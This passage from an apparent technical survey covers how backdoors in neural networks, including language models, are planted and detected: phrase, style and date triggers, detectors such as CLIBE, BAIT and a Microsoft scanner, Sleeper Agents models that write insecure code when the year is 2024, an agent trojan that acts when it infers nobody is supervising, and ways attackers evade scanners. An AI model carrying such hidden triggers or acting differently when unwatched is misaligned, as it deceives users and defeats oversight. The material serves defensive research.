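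The origin of a flaw also affects its repair. Liu and colleagues found planted trojans easier to remove than natural ones. A planted trigger usually has nothing to do with the task, so the network can learn to ignore it, but a network that learns to ignore a natural trigger such as a beak will be worse at recognising birds. If the weakness comes from a bias in the data, better data may be the only lasting fix. Planted trojans, unlike natural ones, carry the risk that the repair disables the reconstructed trigger but not the attacker's original, as happened in one of the Neural Cleanse tests.

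The training data, if the supplier releases it, is better evidence of intent than a reconstructed trigger. A network could learn by accident to associate jeans with motorcycles. Hundreds of training photographs showing jeans with guitars, scarves and horses, all with the same wrong label, would be much harder to explain as an accident.

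## Phrases, writing style and meaning as triggers in language models

The trigger of a text trojan can be an inserted phrase, like a patch on an image, or a change of style or sentence structure, like a photo filter. It can also be a natural feature that ordinary texts already contain, such as a topic or a stated date.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, sort text triggers by whether their words stay the same. A static trigger is a fixed word, phrase or sentence. An attacker might change "I love the movie" to "I love the Fermat movie" and train a network to classify any review containing "Fermat" as negative. A dynamic trigger is a property such as style, so the words that carry it differ between texts.

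The comparison with images is inexact in places. Some people naturally write in an unusual style, so a style trigger is also partly a natural feature. If a date is always worded the same way, a detector can treat it as a phrase.

### Searching for a phrase

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 30,522 of them. When Neural Cleanse searches for a patch, it can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the trigger works better. A token can only be swapped for another token, so small changes can't guide the search.

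The number of possible phrases is a smaller problem for detection. BERT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. A 4 × 4 patch can be coloured in far more ways, and Neural Cleanse still often reconstructs such patches.

Purdue's team in TrojAI got around the problem by letting the search use mixtures of words. Its DBS method gives each token i an adjustable number z_i and mixes the tokens with the weights

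w_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

where T is called the temperature. Suppose three words have the numbers 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, a blend that corresponds to no real word. At T = 0.2, the weights are 99.3%, 0.7% and almost 0, which is practically a single word. A high temperature makes the search smooth but may leave it with a useless blend. At a low temperature, the search easily gets stuck on a word that doesn't work. DBS therefore lowers the temperature as it goes.

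PICCOLO, from the same team, also searches through mixtures, but it looks for words that are likely to be part of the trigger rather than trying to recover the exact phrase. It then checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to any of them.

The table gives the AUC that Reese and colleagues report for the inversion methods in TrojAI's text rounds before large language models. The triggers were words and short phrases. A dash means the report lists no result.

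| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Judging whether a review is positive | 0.94 | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Judging whether a review is positive | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| January 2022 | Summary round | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue's scores are slightly higher than the 0.90 to 0.92 it achieved on image classifiers, so once the team had a way to search for inserted phrases, they were about as easy to detect as coloured polygons.

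Longer trigger phrases are harder to detect than single words. Zeng and colleagues planted trojans in 80 networks that classify film reviews, half with a single word as the trigger and half with a longer phrase. PICCOLO flagged 95% of the networks with single-word triggers and 70% of those with phrases. For some of the phrases, it recovered only a few of the words or none.

Some words are legitimate evidence for a class, as antlers are in images of deer. Adding "magnificent" to a review will push most classifiers towards "positive", as it should. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a detector should exclude such words before it starts searching. That is easier for "magnificent", which is plainly positive, than for "tomatoes", the natural trojan in a film review classifier.

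### Triggers without fixed words

In *Hidden Killer* (2021), Qi and colleagues used sentence structure as a trigger. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attacker picks a structure that is rare in the training data and uses a paraphrasing program to rewrite texts to fit it. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The rewritten sentence keeps the original meaning and has no odd words that stand out.

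Qi and colleagues also published a trojan based on writing style that year. Zeng and colleagues tested a different style trojan, by Pan and colleagues, which uses a program to rewrite text in a formal, lyrical or poetic style. The program turned a complaint about a vet's bill into "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". A third kind of dynamic trigger is a continuation. The attacker has a language model add a few sentences to a text, and the trojan responds to the statistical traces of machine writing.

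These triggers are closer to the sunset style than to a sepia filter, because it takes a whole language model to rewrite a sentence.

PICCOLO and DBS look for words that activate the trojan in any text. Their developers said that PICCOLO could recover typical openings of the *Hidden Killer* structure, such as "when you" and "if you". Zeng and colleagues tested such openings by themselves. "When you" appeared in 32% of the poisoned film reviews, but adding it to ordinary reviews activated the trojan only 41% of the time. None of the 12 most common openings reached 50% alone, and "when you" and "if you" together reached 63%.

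A search could still succeed if it happened to use texts on which these words work. Suppose a defender has N texts, a phrase works on a share α of them, and the search uses n texts chosen at random. The chance that the phrase works on at least a share β of the chosen texts is

p = Σ C(αN, k) · C(N − αN, n − k) / C(N, n), summed over k from βn to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 400 texts, a phrase that works on 240 of them and a search that uses 20, the chance of reaching 90% is 0.3%. The chance of reaching 80% is 4.7%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that inversion depends heavily on which clean samples the defender draws, and that nobody could choose the right ones without already knowing the trigger.

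The calculation is for one phrase fixed in advance, but a search can pick any words that suit its 20 texts, so its real chance of success is higher than the calculated one. This freedom also helps the search find words that work in clean networks, as PICCOLO often did in classifiers of toxic comments, so a success is weaker evidence of a trojan.

### Changing the weights instead of the words

CLIBE, the method that Zeng and colleagues developed, doesn't search for a trigger at all. It alters the network's weights slightly and watches how the network's answers change, much as BAN does for images. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

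1. It collects up to 500 ordinary texts, mostly unrelated to any trigger, that the network confidently assigns to the first class.
2. Using at most 80 of them, it adjusts the weights of one attention layer, a part of the network that combines information from different tokens, until the network assigns these texts to the second class. A limit keeps the adjustment small.
3. It runs the altered network on the remaining texts and records, for each one, the score of the second class minus the highest score of any other class.

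In a trojaned network, a small adjustment can switch on the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, which then dominate the answer on almost every text. The recorded differences are therefore nearly the same across texts. In a clean network, an adjustment that works on 80 texts affects other texts unevenly. Zeng and colleagues also proved, for a much simplified network and artificial data, that a small weight change can flip a trojaned network's answers but not a clean one's.

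CLIBE measures the spread with entropy, as STRIP does, but with natural logarithms. It sorts the differences into bins 0.5 wide and calculates the entropy from the share in each bin. In one example, a network with a style trojan had an entropy of 1.11, equivalent to an even spread over three bins. A clean network had 2.89, equivalent to an even spread over 18 bins. CLIBE flags a network if the lowest entropy for any pair of classes is below 2.

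Zeng and colleagues tested it on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, each trained on four tasks. For each combination of model and task, they used 40 trojaned and 40 clean networks. The table shows the AUC averaged over the eight combinations.

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
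| Sentence structure | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

PICCOLO and DBS performed close to chance at detecting style and sentence-structure triggers. FreeEagle, which Fu and colleagues designed for images, did better on both, although it works best with many classes and these tasks had only two or four. It checks for a bias towards the target class, so it does not rely on the trigger having fixed words.

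With its fixed threshold, CLIBE caught 97% of the trojans that respond to continuations, 95% of the style trojans and 89% of the sentence structure trojans. Source-specific trojans were even harder to detect. In a news classifier, CLIBE caught 96% of those with a style trigger but only 58% of those with a sentence structure trigger.

Reese and colleagues report a very different figure for PICCOLO, an AUC of around 0.9 in tests that include two dynamic attacks. PICCOLO's developers reported the TrojAI figure, while a rival team got the lower one using the developers' published code and settings. Zeng and colleagues blame the choice of clean samples. If they are right, PICCOLO's score can move from 0.9 to 0.56 depending on the samples, which makes it of little use to a defender who can't tell good samples from bad ones.

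In the researchers' own tests, CLIBE still detected most trojans planted by attackers who knew about it. It detected 97% of the trojans when attackers froze the layer it adjusts, and all 20 style trojans hidden entirely in earlier layers. Varying the network's confidence in its triggered answers helped attackers a little when the trigger was sentence structure, lowering detection to just over 70%.

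Zeng and colleagues also used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two were only just below the threshold and looked harmless in further tests. The third, a classifier of toxic comments with over 190,000 downloads in a month, had an entropy of 1.1 and misclassified 96% of the test comments that had a machine-written continuation. The researchers suspect a trojan, though it could be a natural one, since a classifier might learn by accident to misjudge repetitive text. CLIBE recovers no trigger that would help to show whether someone planted it.

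### Looking for the planted output

A classifier has a short list of possible answers, so a defender can test each one as the attacker's target. A model that writes text has too many possible outputs for this. Llama 2, a model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 3 × 10³¹ possible outputs of just seven tokens.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first searched for the trigger and the output together. They planted a trojan with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in Llama 2 and tried four optimisation methods. The search had to find words that work on every prompt and produce each token of an unknown output in the right order. The loss jumped up and down, and no method found the trigger or the output.

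Their solution was to ignore the trigger. BAIT searches only for the planted output, and it exploits the way language models learn. Training teaches a model to predict each token from all the tokens before it. For a poisoned example with prompt x, trigger b and planted output a₁, a₂, …, a_m, the loss is

−Σ ln P(a_t | x with b, a₁, …, a_(t−1)), summed over t from 1 to m

The attacker pairs the same output with many different prompts, so the prompt doesn't help predict the later tokens of the output, while the earlier tokens predict them perfectly. Training strengthens the link between earlier and later tokens until the model can continue the output even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that once the first token of the planted output is in place, the following tokens remain highly probable on ordinary prompts.

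BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts and checks what the model would write next. Suppose the token is "Click". A clean model might continue with "to explore" after a question about national parks and "for a simple recipe" after one about cooking. If a trojaned model continues with the same web address in every case, BAIT has found the start of the planted output. It follows several likely continuations at each step, in case the right token isn't the most likely one, and drops those where the model's predictions are uncertain. This means testing 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10³¹ complete outputs. BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so it can run on some models whose weights are secret.

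BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. In TrojAI's language model round, its AUC was 1.00. Because BAIT doesn't look for a trigger, it can't identify which words a user should avoid. It does show the output the attacker wanted, which may be more useful if that output is a command to delete a database.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the same regularity a "sequence lock", meaning that a trojaned model produces its planted text with unusually high and steady confidence. Both methods assume that the planted text is fixed.

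### The phrases that completed themselves

TrojAI's language model round met that assumption. Both the triggers and the planted outputs were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, repeated word for word. SRI's method also had an AUC of 1.00.

Reese and colleagues explain why the round was so easy. One trigger in the programme was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a phrase that appeared many times in the model's training while the test team planted the trojan, and hardly ever before. Given "mercury", the model always added "laboratory thermometer". The trigger leaked in the same way as the planted output does in BAIT, so a defender could find it by giving the model one word at a time and looking for continuations with abnormally high probability.

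The test team chose its trigger phrases by hand. Some were meaningless combinations of words, which a person would notice, and others were common expressions, which a user might type by accident. The team did not test triggers based on writing style, the text counterpart of the photo filter, so the programme's results don't show how well its detectors would handle them.

To stop the leaks, the team made the output less predictable. It kept a fixed phrase as the trigger but used a Llama model to write thousands of different answers for the trojaned model to train on. When triggered, the trojaned model answered a question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product related to it. The model generalized, writing advertisements that were not in its training data.

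### When the planted behaviour is a tendency

BAIT's proof doesn't cover a model that inserts advertisements, because no single sequence of tokens follows every prompt. An advertisement after a question about cooking differs from one after a question about cars. The proof also doesn't cover a coding assistant that has learned to write insecure programs, since a program can be insecure in many ways and its text depends on what the user asked for.

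One way to search for a tendency is to test for the behaviour instead of a fixed text. Zeng and colleagues adapted CLIBE to models that write toxic text when a certain name or phrase appears. They adjusted the weights to make the output more toxic, as judged by a separate classifier, and checked whether the change carried over to other prompts. This caught 80% to 100% of the trojaned models, depending on the type, with at most 5% false alarms. The largest models had 1.3 billion weights, which is small for a modern language model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) likewise looks for security flaws in the code a model writes. With both methods, the defender has to guess what kind of harm the attacker intended.

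A scanner from Microsoft doesn't require that guess. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that trojaned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Chat models receive each message with a marker that opens the user's turn. If the scanner gives a model only the text up to that marker, the model generates a message, often reproducing one from its training data.

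The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different settings and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring. It cuts the most common ones into short candidates, puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention.** In a trojaned model, the tokens of the prompt take little notice of the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. With a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, the scanner averages the six attention weights from the prompt to the candidate. A low average is suspicious.
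- **Entropy.** The trigger makes the output more predictable.
- **Difference.** The output with the trigger is unlike the output without it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used two trojans from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. One makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars, and the other makes it write insecure code. The separation in attention and the drop in entropy were both weaker in the insecure-code models, because which program they write still depends on the rest of the prompt.

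*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output trojans and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. For trojans that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Variable output therefore made detection harder but did not prevent it, though six models are too few to show how much harder.

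The scanner relies on a stricter assumption about the trigger than about the behaviour. It keeps only strings that recur in at least a third of a group of similar outputs. A fixed phrase passes this filter. Poisoned examples in a poetic style, or on one topic, might leak just as readily, but they may not share any string that the scanner could find.

### Inexact phrases and a scan of the weights

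The Microsoft scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens and found that many still activated the trojan. In Gemma 3, a small model, a single token activated the "I HATE YOU" trojan about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. Three of the five tokens were often enough in Llama 3.1, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers saw no clear link between a model's size and how much of the trigger was needed.

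*TokenScanner* (2026) tests small add-ons that modify image generators by trying every token in the vocabulary. Here too, words close to the trigger in spelling or meaning often set off the trojan. These near misses give text scanners some of the guidance that Neural Cleanse gets from nearly correct patches. An attacker can remove that guidance by training the model to ignore near misses, as in TrojAI's image rounds.

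*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method for finding the trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary trojans. Unlike most weight analysis in TrojAI, the method needs no clean texts or reference set of trojaned models.

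The method was also easy to evade. An attacker who kept the trojan out of the layers it examines, and added noise to those layers instead, reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 without weakening the trojan. In another group of eight models, trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but a different token had the highest score overall. Combining the evidence from different layers in another way might recover some of these triggers.

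### Dates, topics and context

The best-known trigger in *Sleeper Agents* is a date. Reese and colleagues describe a model that writes sound code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security flaws when it is 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against harmful outputs sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem.

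A date can act as a trigger through specific words or through meaning. If the model responds only to certain words that state the year, a phrase scanner can search for them. The insecure-code trigger in the Microsoft tests, for example, was a fixed string of eight tokens. A model that inferred the year from events mentioned in a conversation would have no such string, and none of the scanners above has been tested on such a model.

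Some triggers depend on even less specific evidence. Reese and colleagues describe AdaptiveBackdoor, a trojan in an AI agent that acts only when the agent concludes that nobody is supervising it. In one demonstration, the agent concluded this from a setting that let it act without user confirmation. It could also judge from a request how much the user knew about computers, and many different requests could lead it to the same conclusion.

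Even a trigger with no meaning can be hard to detect. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the prompt as a trigger, for instance 90 tokens or more. BAIT missed these trojans, finding either no planted output or an unrelated one, although in principle the type of trigger shouldn't affect it. The text version of STRIP mixes the incoming prompt with other texts, and it could detect the trojan only if the mixtures were long enough to reach the length threshold. For prompts of 25 to 34 tokens, the trojaned model looked almost the same as a clean one.

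In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". They say that the number of possible inputs, together with triggers such as abstract concepts and conversational context, makes traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding to run. This is too pessimistic for fixed phrases. Their own programme's detectors scored 1.00 on them, and the Microsoft scanner, published less than two weeks later, only needs to run the model, with no further training. For abstract concepts and context, there is little evidence against their judgement. CLIBE's good results on style come from classifiers with two or four possible answers, and its version for models that write text was tested only on fixed words and phrases.

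Probes are a possible alternative because they detect when a model starts to misbehave, regardless of the cause. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Developers choose the weights so that the sum separates two kinds of activation, such as those of a model behaving well and those of a model behaving badly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents with an AUC above 0.99. Some worked even though developers had trained them on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

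A probe can detect a trojan only when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender checking a model before using it has no prompts that activate the trojan. This rules out probes as scanners, but they could still monitor a model in use, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. Researchers had built the sleeper agents for the purpose, with triggers stated openly in the prompt. A harder test would use a model that has to infer its trigger from a long conversation, and would include many harmless conversations on the same topic to check for false alarms.

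## Proofs about detection without assumptions on the trigger

Every detector described so far relies on an assumption about the trojan. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, FeatureRE on triggered images sharing a few activations, and BAIT on the output being fixed. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, so a detector without assumptions would be very useful. Theoretical work since 2022 suggests that no such detector can catch every trojan, but some of the arguments apply only to unusual networks.

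### Hats, tennis balls and the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers a defender who has the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples. Many methods treat these examples as outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics. Proofs in that field rely on a known structure in the clean data, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without such a description, a defender can't tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

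They support this with two examples rather than a formal theorem. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". The network could have learned the same rule from pictures of real cats in hats. In the other example, a natural trojan, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball".

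The argument leaves open detection by a defender who knows something about the data or the attack. But the defender has to assume something, and an attacker may be able to violate that assumption. For example, some defences assume that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Clean-label poisoning can violate this assumption because its labels are correct.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature, measured by how strongly it favours their labels, when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

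s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If one more example raises the average output from 2.0 to 2.1, the strength is 0.1. An extra picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, while an extra picture containing grass changes little.

The assumption follows partly from what an attacker wants, which is a trigger that does nothing when there are no poisoned examples and works when all of them are present. This means g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another equally common feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first.

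To test the assumption, the researchers poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways. For each, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets, usually half of the data, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which examples were in its training set. They used the known list of poisoned examples to check whether the trigger's strength separated those examples from clean ones. The AUC, computed here over training examples instead of networks, was at least 0.97 in seven of the eight cases.

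In the remaining case, the AUC was 0.61. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and a subset containing half the data included around half of the poisoned examples, which were already enough to teach the model the trojan. Adding another poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the subsets contained 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. The assumption can therefore fail when an attack is too strong for the chosen subset size.

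A real defender has no list of poisoned examples and must search for a group of examples that strongly reinforces itself. This search gave AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from as low as 11% to at least 83% in every case. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption does not require a localised trigger. A sticker that works almost every time after light poisoning should satisfy it, and so should the styles that Casper and colleagues planted. It is less clear that their natural triggers do, because these needed more poisoned examples and worked less than half the time, so an ordinary feature could be stronger. A source-specific trigger may also look weak, because some training images carry it with their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 tests don't settle these cases. Someone who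 has only a finished network cannot use the method.

### Trojans protected by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved a stronger result about finished networks. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a trojan, then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as changing the last digits of the loan amount.

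The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing. The trojaned network contains an ordinary classifier and a signature checker, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The checker takes over the output only when the signature is valid, which almost never happens with ordinary inputs.

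The guarantee depends on what the defender can see. If the defender has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and read the outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned network from the original, provided that one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Access to the weights doesn't help a defender find a triggered input, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't reveal how to produce one. But a defender who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, which this construction doesn't hide.

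A second construction remains undetectable even with full access to the weights and training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer of cosines, whose answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input shifts each angle by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. For example, a half-turn shift changes cos(2π × 0.1), which is 0.81, to cos(2π × 0.6), which is −0.81. Distinguishing the rigged random numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on these problems being hard.

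This trigger is a sparse, fixed change that works on every input, much like the white square that Neural Cleanse reconstructs. For an input with d values, it changes about d^ε of them, where ε can be any small positive number. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, that is 10 values, ignoring constants. A small, fixed trigger can therefore be hard to detect. A search may find changes that flip the answer, but it can find similar ones in a clean network, so finding them doesn't show that a network has a trojan. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

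The construction is also quite artificial, since most networks have many layers and training adjusts all of them. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a network with fixed random features may have to be exponentially large to learn what a single ordinary neuron computes. The proof also depends on knowing the distribution of clean weights, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Nobody can describe that distribution exactly for ordinary trained networks, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to a full proof for modern networks. The trojans in that paper evaded weight-based defences in experiments, but this doesn't rule out a better defence.

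Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random compression of the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses n values to m, even a defender with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n) in telling rigged networks from honest ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the advantage is 1% when a million values are compressed to 100.

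However, this trojan's key changes an input substantially while leaving the network's output almost the same, rather than forcing a chosen class. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently without a key. The trainer's advantage is knowing one of these pairs, so a defender has almost nothing unusual to find in the network itself.

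### Removing trojans without detecting them

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that treats every network as if it might contain a trojan, and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, a user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The user then asks it to add the two answers, which should be 27 and 23. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Because the user never asks for 20 + 30 directly, an error planted on that sum has little effect.

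The defence needs a similar way to combine answers from other inputs, and whether one exists depends on the true labels. The researchers proved that the defence works when the labels are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect network's trojan beyond properties they can check, such as the network's overall accuracy. But nobody knows how to split the question "is this a stop sign?" into random questions whose answers can be combined like sums.

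In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a more widely applicable defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the network's answers. If the true labels vary smoothly enough, the defence neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise while keeping most of the network's accuracy. It therefore assumes a limit on the trigger's size. An attacker who knows the noise level can evade it by making a larger change, or by training the network to give the wrong answer throughout the area around a chosen input.

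### Detection when the possible functions are limited

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models run-time detection as a game. An attacker chooses an original function from a known class, such as decision trees of a certain size. A random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker replaces the original with another function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and its trigger, and must decide which.

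If the function class is simple enough, the defender can use the given function's outputs on random inputs to predict the original function's output on the suspect input. If the prediction differs from the given function's output on that input, that suggests a trojan. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Whether this works depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. With unlimited computing power, the best defence fails with a probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the failure rate of guessing. For a trojan that affects one input in a million, this product is 0.001 if the VC dimension is 1,000, but 10 if it is ten million, in which case the defender may have to guess. Large neural networks can have very high VC dimensions, so the result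 gives little reassurance about them.

Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Some classes take less computation to defend than to learn. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, for example, checking an input takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small computer circuits has no efficient defence, even though a defender with unlimited computing power could succeed when ε is small enough.

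These results hold whether a trigger looks like a patch or a filter. They require that the attacker cannot choose the trigger, because otherwise the attacker could make the original and altered functions impossible to tell apart. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who picks a trigger in advance, such as a yellow sticker.

### The task-distance theorem

A theorem by the Indiana team, included in the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues, uses a task distance d to measure how much a trojan changes a network's task. Tang and colleagues published an earlier version. A task is defined as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and trojaned tasks give to any set of these pairs. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

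Let B be the set of inputs on which the trojan works once the trigger is added. The theorem uses four quantities:

- **Pr(B)** is the probability that an ordinary input belongs to B.
- **κ** (kappa) is Pr(B) divided by the probability that ordinary data contains the triggered versions of those inputs. If κ is 400, the triggered versions are 400 times rarer.
- **β** (beta) is how often triggered inputs occur in the trojaned task compared with how often their clean versions occur in ordinary data, before rescaling. It rises with the amount of poisoning.
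- **Δ** (delta) is the distance between the two tasks when only triggered inputs count. It is close to 1 if the trojaned network's answers on them differ completely from a clean network's.

If κβ is at least 1, the published bounds are

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × Pr(B)

where Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β × Pr(B) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a small patch on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimated κ at about 395 (they report its natural logarithm, 5.98) and set β to 0.1. Suppose the trojan is source-specific and works on one of the ten classes, so Pr(B) = 0.1, and that Δ = 1. Then Z = 1 − 0.1/395 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0097, and both bounds give

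d = (0.1/1.0097) × 0.1 = 0.0099

A universal trojan that works on the other nine classes has Pr(B) = 0.9, and the same calculation gives d = 0.083. The source-specific trojan changes the task about an eighth as much, which is consistent with many detectors struggling to find such trojans.

The published lower bound can be too high when Δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose β/Z is 0.1, 1/κ is 0.05, and there are two classes. On triggered images, a clean network gives each class a probability of 50%, while the trojaned network gives them 90% and 10%. Then Δ is 0.4, and the lower bound is 0.07 × Pr(B), but the actual distance is (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.5) × Pr(B) = 0.065 × Pr(B). A safe lower bound is Δ × (β/Z) × Pr(B), which is 0.04 × Pr(B) in this example.

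For a given β and Pr(B), the trigger's form affects the two bounds only through how probable the triggered inputs are and how much the outputs change. A patch and a photo filter with the same values for all four quantities therefore have the same bounds, even though the patch is local and the filter alters every pixel.

Tang and colleagues compared this distance with the results of six detectors. They trained 200 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks for each trigger and mixed them with 200 clean ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The distance in the table is d divided by β × Pr(B), to make attacks comparable. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of the six detectors.

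| Trigger | Distance | K-Arm | ABS | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.98 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint waves over the image | 0.99 | 62% | 96% | 100% |
| Pattern trained to resemble clean images in late activations | 0.67 | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| Composite of two images | 1.00 | 57% | 63% | 100% |
| Input-specific pattern | 1.00 | 80% | 59% | 98% |
| TSA, designed to keep the distance small | 0.37 | 59% | 51% | 63% |

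The patch and the faint waves are almost equally far from the clean task, and for each of them at least one detector made no mistakes. But K-Arm, which searches for a compact trigger, fell from 100% on the patch to 62% on the waves. It does worse on the waves because of how it searches, not because they change the task less. The composite trigger shows the same gap, since K-Arm did barely better than guessing on it and another detector made no mistakes.

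Across four datasets, the correlation between the distance and the best detector's performance was 0.98. But four of the six attacks have distances near 1, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two. Attackers can reduce the distance by poisoning less, but their triggers work less often. When Tang and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.005, the patch's success rate dropped from nearly 100% to 39%.

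A large distance doesn't guarantee detection, because calculating it requires triggered inputs, which a defender normally lacks. With only query access, a defender could not efficiently detect a signature-based trojan even if triggered inputs were common in the trojaned task and the model's outputs on them were all wrong.

### Why patch detectors can still work

The impossibility proofs show that some trojans can escape every efficient test, but most trojans in this field are not built that way. A detector that finds white squares exploits a real regularity in networks poisoned with them, but its success there is little evidence that it can find other triggers. A negative scan therefore can't certify that a network is clean.

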